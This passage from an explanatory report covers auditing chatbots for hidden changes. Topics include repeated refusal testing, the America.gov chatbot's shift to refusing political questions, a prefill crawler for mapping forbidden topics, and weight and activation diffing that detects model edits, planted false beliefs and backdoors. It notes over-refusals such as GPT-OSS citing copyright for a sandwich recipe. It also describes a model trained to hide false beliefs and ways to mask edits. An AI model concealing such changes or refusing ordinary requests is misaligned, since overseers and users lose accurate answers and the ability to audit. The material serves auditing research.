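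The newsroom can use this design. If a chatbot stops answering questions about the Velmar Dam, an otherwise identical question about a foreign dam will show whether the restriction is specific to Velmar. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) gives a small example from the 2024 US election, in which Claude 3 Haiku declined to estimate Kamala Harris's favourability but estimated Donald Trump's. A tester who had asked only about Harris might have concluded that the model avoided all such estimates.

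There is less evidence about changes from one version to the next. The 2024 disinformation study found far more refusals from Llama 2 and Gemma than from Llama 3 and Gemini, but some of the newer models were also larger. Standard refusal tests such as XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that can sound dangerous, could help detect new refusals. The models in the *Door-in-the-Face* study refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts. Rates this low make the test a poor way to rank those models, but a jump to 10% would be obvious. XSTest doesn't cover particular political facts, so the newsroom still needs its own questions.

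### Mapping forbidden topics

Fixed questions can't reveal a refusal on a subject that nobody thought to include. Rager and colleagues' Iterated Prefill Crawler searches for such subjects in four steps:

1. A program asks about "a sensitive topic" and starts the model's reply with the opening of a list of forbidden topics. The model continues the list.
2. The program keeps the first ten items and removes any it has already found.
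3. For each new item, the model writes six requests about it and then tries to answer them. The program counts the topic as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time.
4. The program picks a forbidden topic at random and uses it to start the next round.

The researchers tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published training data includes 36 kinds of request it should refuse. With 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 31 of them according to the paper's abstract, or 30 according to the detailed results. Asking the model directly what it wouldn't discuss revealed 28. On DeepSeek-R1-70B, asking directly did not reveal the politically sensitive topics, but the crawler found topics including Taiwan, protests, human rights and the Chinese political system.

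A checker could look for new refusals by running the crawler on two versions of a model and comparing the lists. This requires an endpoint that allows prefilling, and in 2025 the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. The crawler may also miss a topic that only an outside filter blocks, since nothing in the model would cause it to list that topic.

Rager and colleagues found that refusals can appear unintentionally. The search company Perplexity had trained a version of DeepSeek-R1, called R1 1776, to remove political censorship. At full precision, the model answered questions on all ten groups of sensitive topics that its 8-bit quantized version refused. Perplexity's API gave similar refusals, and an engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version but served the quantized one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

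### America.gov, September 29 and 30, 2026

America.gov is a chatbot that answers questions using about 29,000 US government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built it, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it, and it uses Gemini and Grok, as Stan (2026) reported in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*.

President Trump launched America.gov in Washington on Tuesday, September 29. Its chatbot at first contradicted him, telling Associated Press reporters that official sources showed no fraud on a scale that changed the result of the 2020 election, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that when the reporters asked about the election again, while Trump was still speaking, the chatbot said it couldn't answer "political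 questions". It gave the same response about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions. A copy of the story, ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), is time-stamped noon in Washington, so the refusals had begun by then.

Daniel Dale, a fact-checker at CNN, also questioned the chatbot on Tuesday. It answered that Joe Biden had won by 306 electoral votes to 232, and it rejected Trump's claim that he inherited the worst inflation in history. On Wednesday it refused to answer Dale's questions about the election, inflation and "numerous other topics", according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026).

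The news agency AFP got a different result on inflation. According to its report, published in The Straits Times as *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the chatbot refused on Wednesday to discuss fraud in the 2020 election, which it had discussed the day before. But it still said that official data did not support the claim of "worst inflation ever" under Biden. AFP and Dale may have asked at different times, and their questions differed slightly.

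Reporters at Axios got different answers from the chatbot in one morning. At about 9:15 on Wednesday, it told Lotz that it did not provide "political commentary, including election results". It also refused to discuss the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, or Barack Obama's birthplace. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but the chatbot told a colleague in northwest Arkansas that Biden had won. In Jacksonville, Florida, two wordings of the election question got different responses. When Lotz's article appeared at about 4:45 that afternoon, the chatbot again told Lotz that Biden won in 2020 and that Obama was born in Hawaii.

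The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The GSA did not immediately answer Axios's questions about the chatbot's guardrails, and the chatbot refused to share its instructions.

A new instruction or filter is the best explanation for Tuesday's change. Several subjects became off limits within hours of the launch, and the refusals gave politics as the reason. Chance alone is a poor explanation for this. If the system always refuses a given question with probability r, it will answer on one day and refuse on the next with probability

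$$r(1-r) \le \frac{1}{4}$$

Raw Story describes three of Dale's questions that went this way: who won in 2020, whether there was widespread fraud, and whether Trump inherited record inflation. If the responses were independent, the chance of that was at most (¼)³, or one in 64. The real chance is higher, because reporters are more likely to write about answers that change, and one cause might affect all three responses.

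What happened on Wednesday is harder to explain. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, suggested several innocent causes to Axios. A model could answer or refuse a borderline political question by chance. Gemini and Grok might also handle such a question differently, which would fit the conflicting answers in New Jersey and Arkansas.

Nesting's other suggestion is the site's cache, which can't create a refusal but can spread one. If the system happened to refuse once and the cache stored that refusal, other people who asked the same question could get it for up to two hours, and a random refusal would look like a policy. But a cache that expires after two hours couldn't have carried Tuesday's answers over to Wednesday morning.

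Somebody most likely changed the instructions on Tuesday, and perhaps again on Wednesday. The results were probably inconsistent because of chance, the cache or the use of two models. But no one outside the government has shown this, and the word "reprogrammed" in Raw Story's headline is stronger than the evidence. AFP was right to say it was unclear whether the administration had changed the settings.

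### What a timed test would have settled

A modest test could have separated these causes. Imagine a program that asks three questions every ten minutes from three cities, starting at the launch:

- Who won the 2020 presidential election?
- Who won the 2012 presidential election?
- How do I renew a passport?

The program sends each question in a fixed wording, which the cache can answer, and in a fresh wording, which it probably can't. That makes 108 requests an hour, or about 3,300 between Tuesday morning and late Wednesday afternoon.

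| Cause | What the test would show |
|---|---|
| New instruction or filter | Refusals of freshly worded questions jump in all three cities at about the same time |
| Two models | Answers and refusals mix at a steady rate, and each goes with a different writing style |
| Cache | The fixed wording gets an identical response for up to two hours, while fresh wordings get varied ones |
| Chance | Freshly worded questions get refusals at a steady rate, with no link to style, place or time |

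The 2012 question would show how broad a new rule was. If the chatbot refused that one too, the rule probably covered elections in general. If it named Obama as the winner in 2012 but wouldn't name Biden in 2020, the rule would look aimed at a result that the president disputes. If it couldn't answer even the passport question, the problem would probably be an ordinary outage.

Each hour, the program would ask 18 freshly worded questions about 2020, which is enough for a clear result. If the chatbot refused 2 of them in one hour and 15 in the next, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.00003. Multiplying by 30, to account for comparing about 30 pairs of neighbouring hours, would raise it to only about 0.001.

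If the refusals had several causes, the patterns from each would overlap, but the timing would still help. If refusals jumped at 11:40 on Tuesday, for example, investigators could ask the GSA about that precise moment.

### Locating a change

The same approach works for other chatbots, and many of them allow more comparisons than America.gov does. A checker who notices a new refusal or a changed answer can take these steps:

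1. Repeat the question at least 20 times, in a new chat each time, over a period longer than any cache lasts. Save the exact text and time of every response.
2. Ask matched control questions. If the answers to these have changed too, the cause is probably a general one, such as a new model or a fault.
3. Vary the wording, language and region. If only questions that contain Ada Morell's name fail, suspect a filter that searches for it. If only one country is affected, suspect a local rule or a gradual rollout.
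4. Switch web search off. If the old answer returns, the cause is probably in the search results.
5. Ask through the API as well as the app, using both the general model name and a pinned version. A change in the app alone points to its system prompt, filters or router. A change under the general name but not the pinned version suggests that the name now leads to a different model.
6. Look for error codes or other signs that a filter, and not the model, stopped the answer.
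7. Read the system prompt, if the company publishes it, and compare it with an earlier copy. Then send the question through the API with each prompt in turn.
8. If the developer has published the weights, run them on another computer. If they still give the old answer there, the company may be serving different weights, or something around the model may have changed.

No single comparison is conclusive, because an app and an API may differ in their prompts, search tools, filters and temperature at the same time, and the provider may have updated a filter applied to a pinned version. The checker should change one thing at a time where the service allows it.

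Three incidents involving Grok on X in 2025 came from modified system prompts. xAI's side blamed the changes on rogue employees and a bad update. A modified system prompt usually reaches every user of the product, and its effects are strongest on the subjects it mentions. API requests that don't include the prompt should be unaffected. Steps 5 and 7 are therefore the most useful here, and the New York Times used a version of them when it ran Grok with several of its past prompts and with none. Reading the published prompt isn't enough, because an employee who changes the live prompt without permission is unlikely to update the public copy.

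The infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 had no such pattern, and a reader of its system prompt would have found nothing wrong. According to Chauvin and colleagues, they went undetected for weeks although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. A person who asked one question at that point had an 84% chance of missing the fault altogether. It takes 18 independent requests to have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once:

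$$1 - 0.84^{18} \approx 0.957$$

Even then, an affected request may produce a normal answer. The requests should also come from several accounts, because a service may keep sending one user's requests to the same machines. Unlike a prompt aimed at one subject, a fault of this kind should also affect the control questions.

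## Reading a factual edit from the weights

If a chatbot still gives Ada Morell's birthplace as Lyon, the altered answer, when it runs without a system prompt, filter or web search, the change is probably in the weights. Someone who has the weights file can look for the edit there, sometimes without knowing which fact was changed.

### Subtracting one version from the other

An auditor who has both versions of the model can subtract the old weights from the new ones to see which matrices changed. A ROME edit changes a single matrix and a MEMIT or AlphaEdit edit usually changes five or six, whereas ordinary retraining changes nearly all of them.

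The differences also form a pattern. Suppose that the edited matrix has only three rows and two columns:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.30\\-0.20&0.70\\0.10&-0.40\end{pmatrix}\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.52&0.46\\-0.21&0.62\\0.13&-0.16\end{pmatrix}$$

$$W'-W=\begin{pmatrix}0.02&0.16\\-0.01&-0.08\\0.03&0.24\end{pmatrix}$$

Every row of the difference is a multiple of (1, 8), so the difference has rank one. Rank is the number of independent rows needed to build all the others. Retraining might instead leave this difference:

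$$\begin{pmatrix}0.02&-0.01\\0.03&0.04\\-0.01&0.02\end{pmatrix}$$

Here no row is a multiple of another, so the rank is two, the most that two columns allow. In GPT-2 XL the rank could be as high as 1,600, so a difference of rank one would not arise by chance.

In practice, storing the edited weights at limited precision adds small rounding errors that raise the rank of the difference. The auditor can separate these errors from the edit with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by size. One large piece followed by many tiny ones suggests a single edit. A LoRA also leaves a low-rank difference in each matrix it changes, but it usually changes matrices in many layers.

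### From the difference to the subject

The difference can also reveal whom the edit was about, as Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*. In ROME's formula, each row of the difference is a multiple of C⁻¹ times the subject's key, so multiplying by C recovers the key's direction. With the earlier C, which had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, (1, 8) becomes (4, 8). That points the same way as (1, 2), the key for Ada Morell.

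The auditor then runs a list of names through the old model and ranks them by how closely their keys match this direction. Morell would score 1, a name with the key (1, 1.5) would score 0.99, and a name with the key (2, 0) would score 0.45. Real keys have thousands of entries, which makes similar names easier to tell apart.

When a batch of edits changes different subjects, the rank of the weight difference normally equals the number of edits. Sun and colleagues made 10, 50 or 100 edits at a time with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and recovered 93% to 100% of the subjects on average. They could recover only subjects on their candidate list, so an auditor whose list left out dam engineers wouldn't find Morell.

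To find which fact about each subject was edited, the team tried many sentence templates, such as "{} was born in", on both versions of the model. Edits tend to make a model overconfident, so the template with the largest relative drop in uncertainty is the best guess. For MEMIT edits to CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, the right template ranked first 35% to 57% of the time and in the top 20 at least 94% of the time. Running that template on the old model can then recover the original answer.

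Sun and colleagues also tried to identify the subjects using only the output probabilities of the two versions. With 100 edits, they found 43% to 96% of them this way, compared with 94% to 99% using the weights. The weights are therefore most useful when someone has changed many facts at once. However, an editor who expects this analysis can partly disguise the subjects.

Subtraction can also reveal some of what ordinary fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) took the 20 largest components of the difference for two matrices in every layer, then measured how strongly the model's internal activity aligned with them as it processed new text. On three models that had undergone unlearning, this method flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about the removed subject. On popular open models, it showed that fine-tuning had emphasised mathematics, emoji and Chinese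 ideological content, among other things.

This method finds themes more easily than single facts, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) notes that it can detect only behaviours that appear in the sample texts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) instead describes a method that translates the largest pieces directly into words. It is used to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off, but the same idea might reveal "Lyon" in the difference left by an edit.

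### Testing a suspect fact without the old version

An auditor may have only the later version of a model, for example when a stranger uploads an altered model without saying where it came from. *Has this Fact been Edited?* tests whether a classifier can tell edited facts from unedited ones in that situation.

The researchers edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, then asked the models about each fact in different words than the edit used. They recorded the internal activity in the last layer at the end of the question and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens. They used both to train AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple decision trees and gives more weight to the cases earlier trees got wrong. It needed only 126 training examples, half of them edited.

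The table gives F1 scores for CounterFact and zsRE, a set of question-and-answer facts. F1 combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 92.7% |
| MEMIT | 88.7% | 77.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
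| MEND | 81.4% | 59.4% | 72.5% | 53.6% |
| MALMEN | 76.0% | 62.0% | 70.4% | 67.7% |
| None (control) | 48.0% | 46.2% | 49.8% | 49.6% |

MEND and MALMEN train a second network to compute the weight changes. Their edits may be harder to find because they mostly affect the last few layers and leave less contrast between edited and unedited facts. MEND raised GPT-J's confidence in both edited and unedited facts, while MALMEN raised its confidence in edited facts only slightly. For MEND on GPT-2 XL and CounterFact, using only the probabilities, not the internal activity, raised the F1 score from 53.6% to 73.0%.

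Half the facts in each test were edited, but a real search would probably involve a much smaller share, which would make these scores worse. For ROME on GPT-J and CounterFact, the published figures imply that the classifier caught 90% of edited facts and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. If an auditor tested 1,000 facts and only Morell's birthplace had been altered, the classifier would probably flag it, along with about 87 unaltered ones. It would be more useful for ranking which facts to investigate than for proving that a particular fact was edited.

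It also did worse when edited and unedited facts had the same answer, for example when Morell's birthplace had been edited to Lyon and someone else really was born there. For MEMIT on GPT-J, the F1 score on zsRE fell from 88.7% to 71.3%.

Other results are more encouraging for auditors. In most cases the 10 most likely tokens worked almost as well as the top 1,000, so an endpoint that returns logprobs might be enough for a version of this test. A classifier trained on edits to GPT-J also worked about as well on edits to a fine-tuned version of it. The auditor could therefore train a classifier on a public base model, but would have to guess the editing method, because each classifier in the study was tested only on edits made with the method it was trained on.

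### Recovering the inserted answer

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, describe a method called EditScope that doesn't need a suspect fact. It makes the model produce the inserted answer without any question about the subject:

1. Make 600 practice edits, each inserting a known answer into a separate copy of the matrix.
2. Put each edited matrix into the model in turn and give the model the same five meaningless tokens.
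3. Train the other weights in that layer until the model responds with the inserted answer.
4. Put in the suspect matrix and read the response.

For Morell, the response should be "Lyon". The method works because ROME makes the inserted answer so dominant that it leaves a strong trace in the matrix. On ROME edits, it also identified 87% to 99.7% of the inserted answers for kinds of fact it hadn't been trained on.

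"Lyon" alone doesn't show whose birthplace changed, or even that the edit concerned a birthplace. A separate classifier, used to identify which of 30 kinds of fact had changed, was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL but only 27% of the time on Llama 3 8B, where guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

The researchers made the practice edits on the original model, which some auditors wouldn't have, so the results don't show how well EditScope would work without access to that model. An auditor who does have the original can subtract its weights from the deployed model's to see which weights changed.

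### Bringing back the old answer

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues apply an SVD to the edited matrix itself and delete its largest components, which tend to contain the edit. On GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's change. On Llama 3 8B, the edit was spread over several components.

The table shows how often EditScope named the inserted answer, and how often deleting pieces brought back the original model's next token.

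| Method and model | Inserted answer named | Original token restored |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 94.5% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 80.0% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 62.9% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 54.9% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 74.4% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7% | 71.0% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 81% |
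| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 64% |

EditScope almost completely failed on AlphaEdit, probably because AlphaEdit makes the inserted answer less dominant. But Sun and colleagues recovered nearly all the subjects of AlphaEdit edits by subtracting the old weights from the new ones, so auditors have good reason to keep old versions of a model.

The last column shows the best case, because it uses whichever number of deleted pieces worked best. That number was 15 or fewer for ROME but 475 and 2,162 for AlphaEdit, and an auditor wouldn't know it in advance. Removing an edit was also easier than restoring the correct answer. In one example, Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series even at the best setting.

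Deleting pieces can also help show whether anyone has edited a model. The team removed between 0 and 15 pieces and compared the model's continuations of 100 random Wikipedia passages. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage after a ROME edit and 1.37 without one. The difference was smaller for Llama 3 8B, which averaged 1.84 after an edit and 1.36 without one.

An operator may want to remove a malicious edit while keeping legitimate corrections. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* by shrinking only the parts of the largest singular components that matter for chosen facts. Their results suggest that a moderate number of edits can still be separated from one another, but someone must first identify the malicious ones.

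### Evidence that the old fact survives

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits to different facts depend on the same weights. They trained a single mask, which sets some weights in the edited matrix to zero and keeps the rest. The training goal was to make the original answer more probable than the inserted one for 3,000 separate ROME edits.

On GPT-2 XL, the mask removed 10% of the weights in that matrix and reversed 83% of those edits. It also reversed 82% of 1,700 edits held out of training. The paper's summary of its results for ROME and MEMIT on three models says the method reversed 80% of training edits and over 70% of new ones, although the figure for new ROME edits on Qwen2.5 was 68%.

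The results for new edits suggest that editing suppresses the old fact instead of erasing it. The mask only removes weights and was not trained on those facts, so if "Turin" becomes more probable than "Lyon" again, the information must come from what remains of the model. The test is fairly lenient, since "Turin" only has to be more probable than "Lyon". The model's top token matched the original's for 60% to 78% of new edits.

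Holmov and colleagues also studied how the suppression works in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2. The edited layer adds an unusually strong signal, and the attention parts of later layers, which carry information between tokens, respond to it too strongly. The feed-forward parts behave much as before. With the mask already in place, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits seem to depend on this route. This may help explain why related questions can still get the old answer after an edit.

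An auditor could apply such a mask to a suspect model and repeat a set of factual questions. If Morell's birthplace changed back to Turin while the control answers stayed the same, that would be good evidence of an edit. The finding may not apply to other ways of altering a model, such as AlphaEdit, MEND, fine-tuning or unlearning, which the study didn't test.

### Where these results stop

The editing experiments used open models with at most 8 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models in use. Reversal worked less well on Qwen2.5-7B than on the much smaller GPT-2 XL, so the best figures may not hold for a frontier model.

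The researchers also knew which editing method they were looking for. Someone checking a deployed model wouldn't know whether an intruder had used ROME or AlphaEdit. The intruder could also have used neither and trained the model on thousands of false articles instead. *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves edits made by fine-tuning to future work.

The clearest results from subtraction also depend on there being no large retraining between the two versions. If a developer retrains the model and edits Morell's birthplace before the next release, the two differences add up. In the small example above, the total would be

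$$\begin{pmatrix}0.04&0.15\\0.02&-0.04\\0.02&0.26\end{pmatrix}$$

After further training, the rows of the weight difference are no longer multiples of one another. An edit might still stand out as the largest component of the difference after light fine-tuning, but heavy retraining could hide it. An auditor inside the company could ask for the copies saved during development and subtract each from the next. If the edit was a separate step and the company kept the copies from just before and just after it, the rank-one difference would be visible again.

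## Finding differences that nobody thought to test for

Model diffing compares two models' outputs or internal activity to find how they differ, and it can start without a guess about what changed. A canary set, by contrast, covers only the facts someone thought to include, and subtracting one version's weights from another's identifies an edit's subject only if its name is on the auditor's list.

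Most of this research looks for unexpected changes in behaviour rather than altered facts. For example, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that model diffing could have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before the public saw it. Some methods use internal activity and so need the weights of both versions, while others need only the models' answers.

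### Internal activity on unrelated text

The simplest internal method is to give both versions the same text and subtract one version's activity from the other's. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded the activity in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences:

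$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{new}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{old}}_{n,j}\right)$$

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up a model's activity at token j of text n, and N is the number of texts. Averaging removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves a shift in one direction that stays the same whatever the model is reading.

One way to interpret this push is to insert it into the model during a simple repetition exercise and see which tokens the model produces. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". Another way, called steering, is to add a multiple of the push to the model's activity while it writes. When the researchers steered a model that had been trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

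The team tested 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents like those of Slocum and colleagues. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results and could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on details, with the first scoring at least four out of five for 30% of the models and the second for 1%. A high score on a false-fact model required identifying specific claims, such as the 450°F oven.

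If someone had trained a model on thousands of articles that put Morell's birth in Lyon, this method might point an auditor towards dams or engineers, even if nobody had thought to ask about either. The auditor may not need the version from just before the change. The agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared a model trained on false facts with a much earlier version, from before its general training as a chatbot. In those experiments, though, the false-fact training always came last.

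The trace is also easy to weaken. It seems to arise because all the training documents share a subject, so a constant push towards that subject helps the model predict every one of them. When the researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 false documents, the trace became much fainter even with only a tenth as much web text. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than two out of five, the score for naming the general subject. The added text also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Someone who wanted to hide a change could therefore do so easily, and a developer who mixes training data for ordinary reasons could hide one by accident. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace.

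Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe a method that copes better with mixed data. It compares the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

where ℓ is the score of token v after text x. With the suggested settings, a program looks at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it notes the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token made the list. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the changes are random, "Lyon" should appear about 30 times in the 30,000 positions. If it appears 3,000 times, an auditor has something to investigate, even though the model may never have come close to writing "Lyon" in any of those texts.

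This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part false documents. It also did well on a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI grading systems reward and then trained to hide them. One pass over ordinary text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. These tokens included "chocolate", because one belief was that the graders prefer recipes with chocolate. Spanish text produced words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, so the choice of text affects what an auditor can find.

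The method produces a list of words rather than claims, so an auditor who sees "chocolate" on it knows which topic to investigate but not which claims about chocolate the model treats as true. The method also needs the scores for all tokens, not just the few that some endpoints return, so in practice it requires the weights or the developer's help.

In both studies, the false facts came from training on documents rather than from a direct edit. A single ROME or AlphaEdit edit, which is meant to leave other inputs unaffected, may not produce a constant shift that can be detected.

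### One dictionary for two models

Averages can show only changes that appear in nearly every text. To find changes that appear in only some texts, researchers break a model's activity down into features, which are directions in the activity that each tend to go with a recognisable subject or behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of such features for one model and rebuilds the activity at each token from a few of them, such as "hiking trails" and "giving directions".

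A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models. Each feature i has a strength, fᵢ, and two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activity. The relative length of these directions shows which model uses the feature:

$$R_i^A=\frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

If the directions have lengths 3 and 3, R is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If they have lengths 3 and 0.1, R is 0.97 and the feature belongs almost entirely to model A. Training favours shared features over the exclusive ones an auditor wants, because a shared feature reduces the rebuilding error for both models at once.

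Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder deals with this by reserving space for differences. In their main experiments, the dictionary had 131,072 features. They set aside 5% for model A, 5% for model B and 90% for both. The training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\sum\left(\Big\|x^A-\sum_{i\in A\cup S}f_i d_i^A\Big\|^2+\Big\|x^B-\sum_{i\in B\cup S}f_i d_i^B\Big\|^2\right)+\alpha\mathcal L_{\text{aux}}$$

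where x is a model's real activity, A and B are the reserved sets and S is the shared one. The first two terms measure how badly the features rebuild each model's activity. Features reserved for A never help to rebuild B, so nothing pushes them to become shared. The last term, with a small weight α, revives features that have stopped responding to anything.

The training data were 100 million pairs of activity recorded from the middle layers of the two models, half from web pages and half from chats. The models could have quite different designs. If one read "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", a program paired the activity at the last token of each. Collecting the data took a day on three chips, and training took about a day on one high-end chip.

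### What the crosscoder found

The first comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Qwen's exclusive features included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. The second comparison was between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model also had a party-alignment feature, and GPT-OSS had a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds.

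Earlier work, including Rager and colleagues' study of forbidden topics, had led the researchers to expect the political features. They hadn't known about the copyright mechanism, so it is the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for.

A label such as "party alignment" comes from another AI model that reads the texts where the feature is strongest, so it could be wrong. Steering is a way to check it. The researchers changed the activity x at every token to

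$$x'=x+\alpha\,s_{\max}\,d_i$$

where dᵢ is the feature's direction, s_max is the greatest strength the feature reached in the training data, and α sets the size and sign of the change. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. With a positive α it produced propaganda, and with a negative α it gave a more truthful answer. Over 30 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects, ratings by Claude Opus 4.1 rose and fell with α in Qwen but hardly moved when the team steered Llama with the same feature.

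Steering also showed the limits of the copyright feature. With a positive α, GPT-OSS refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. With a negative α, it stopped refusing requests for song lyrics and passages from novels, but usually made up the text. An answer that an auditor gets by steering, like one obtained by prefilling, could therefore be made up.

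### False alarms and unstable results

A crosscoder with space reserved for exclusive features will fill that space whether or not the models differ that much. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but generally also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than flagging a spurious one. That is reasonable if someone has time to check the results.

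Of the roughly 6,550 features reserved for Qwen, 5,129 were active and had a usable label. Llama had 4,133 such features. Claude picked out 251 of the Qwen features and 351 of the Llama features as potentially important. Most concerned general subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Some of these subjects appeared in both models' exclusive sets, even though the two models refused such requests in similar ways. A random sample of features that passed the strictest test of exclusivity included features about hiking trails for Llama and leap years for Qwen.

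Finding a feature in only one model also shows a difference in how the models represent something, not in what they know. Llama can discuss the Chinese Communist Party well without Qwen's feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. An auditor who found a "Lyon" feature only in the newer version of a model would still have to show that it affects the model's answers.

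The researchers trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder three times with different random starting points, and the results varied.

| Exclusive feature | Runs that found it, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Party alignment (Qwen) | 3 |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 2 |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 2 |
| Chinese lending abroad (Qwen) | 2 |
| Origins of COVID-19 (Qwen) | 1 |
| South China Sea (Qwen) | 1 |

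The broadest political feature appeared every time, and some of the narrowest appeared only once. This is discouraging for anyone looking for a single altered fact, which is much narrower than anything in the table. An auditor should at least train several crosscoders and not be reassured by a clean result from just one.

### Narrow changes between two versions

Comparing Llama with Qwen is also unlike comparing last month's version of a model with this month's. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method had trouble when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for that case. It adds a term to the training that concerns only the difference between the versions:

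$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\Big\|(b-a)-\sum_{i\notin S}f_i\,(d_i^{\text{new}}-d_i^{\text{old}})\Big\|^2$$

Here, a is the old version's activity and b is the new version's. The sum leaves out the shared features, so only the unshared features can account for the difference. The unshared features make up 80% of the dictionary, though fewer of them can be active at once.

The researchers also made the difference easier to see. They had the old version answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the new version answer the rest, then ran both versions on all the resulting texts. If fine-tuning has changed how a model answers, the training data then includes the changed answers.

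In a test on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, which checked the three top-ranked features for each, Delta-Crosscoder found at least one feature that demonstrably controlled the trained-in behaviour in all ten. An earlier design with a designated shared set did so in six, and standard crosscoders in about half or fewer. In most cases only the top-ranked feature had an effect, so the second- and third-ranked features were often false leads. In a comparison of two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, every R value for the non-shared features was between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out as a difference.

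Two of the ten models had learned false facts, one about a vote on abortion in Kansas and the other about baking cakes. In each, a single feature explained most of the change. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but said they do when the researchers steered it with the cake feature. The feature's strongest examples included the words "cake", "temperature" and "450", so an auditor could have read the false figure from the results.

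This is the most encouraging result for altered facts in the crosscoder research, but it comes from only two cases, both with heavy training on one subject. The standard set-up also included the fine-tuning data when it was available. An auditor investigating an undisclosed alteration wouldn't have that data, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

### Comparing only the answers

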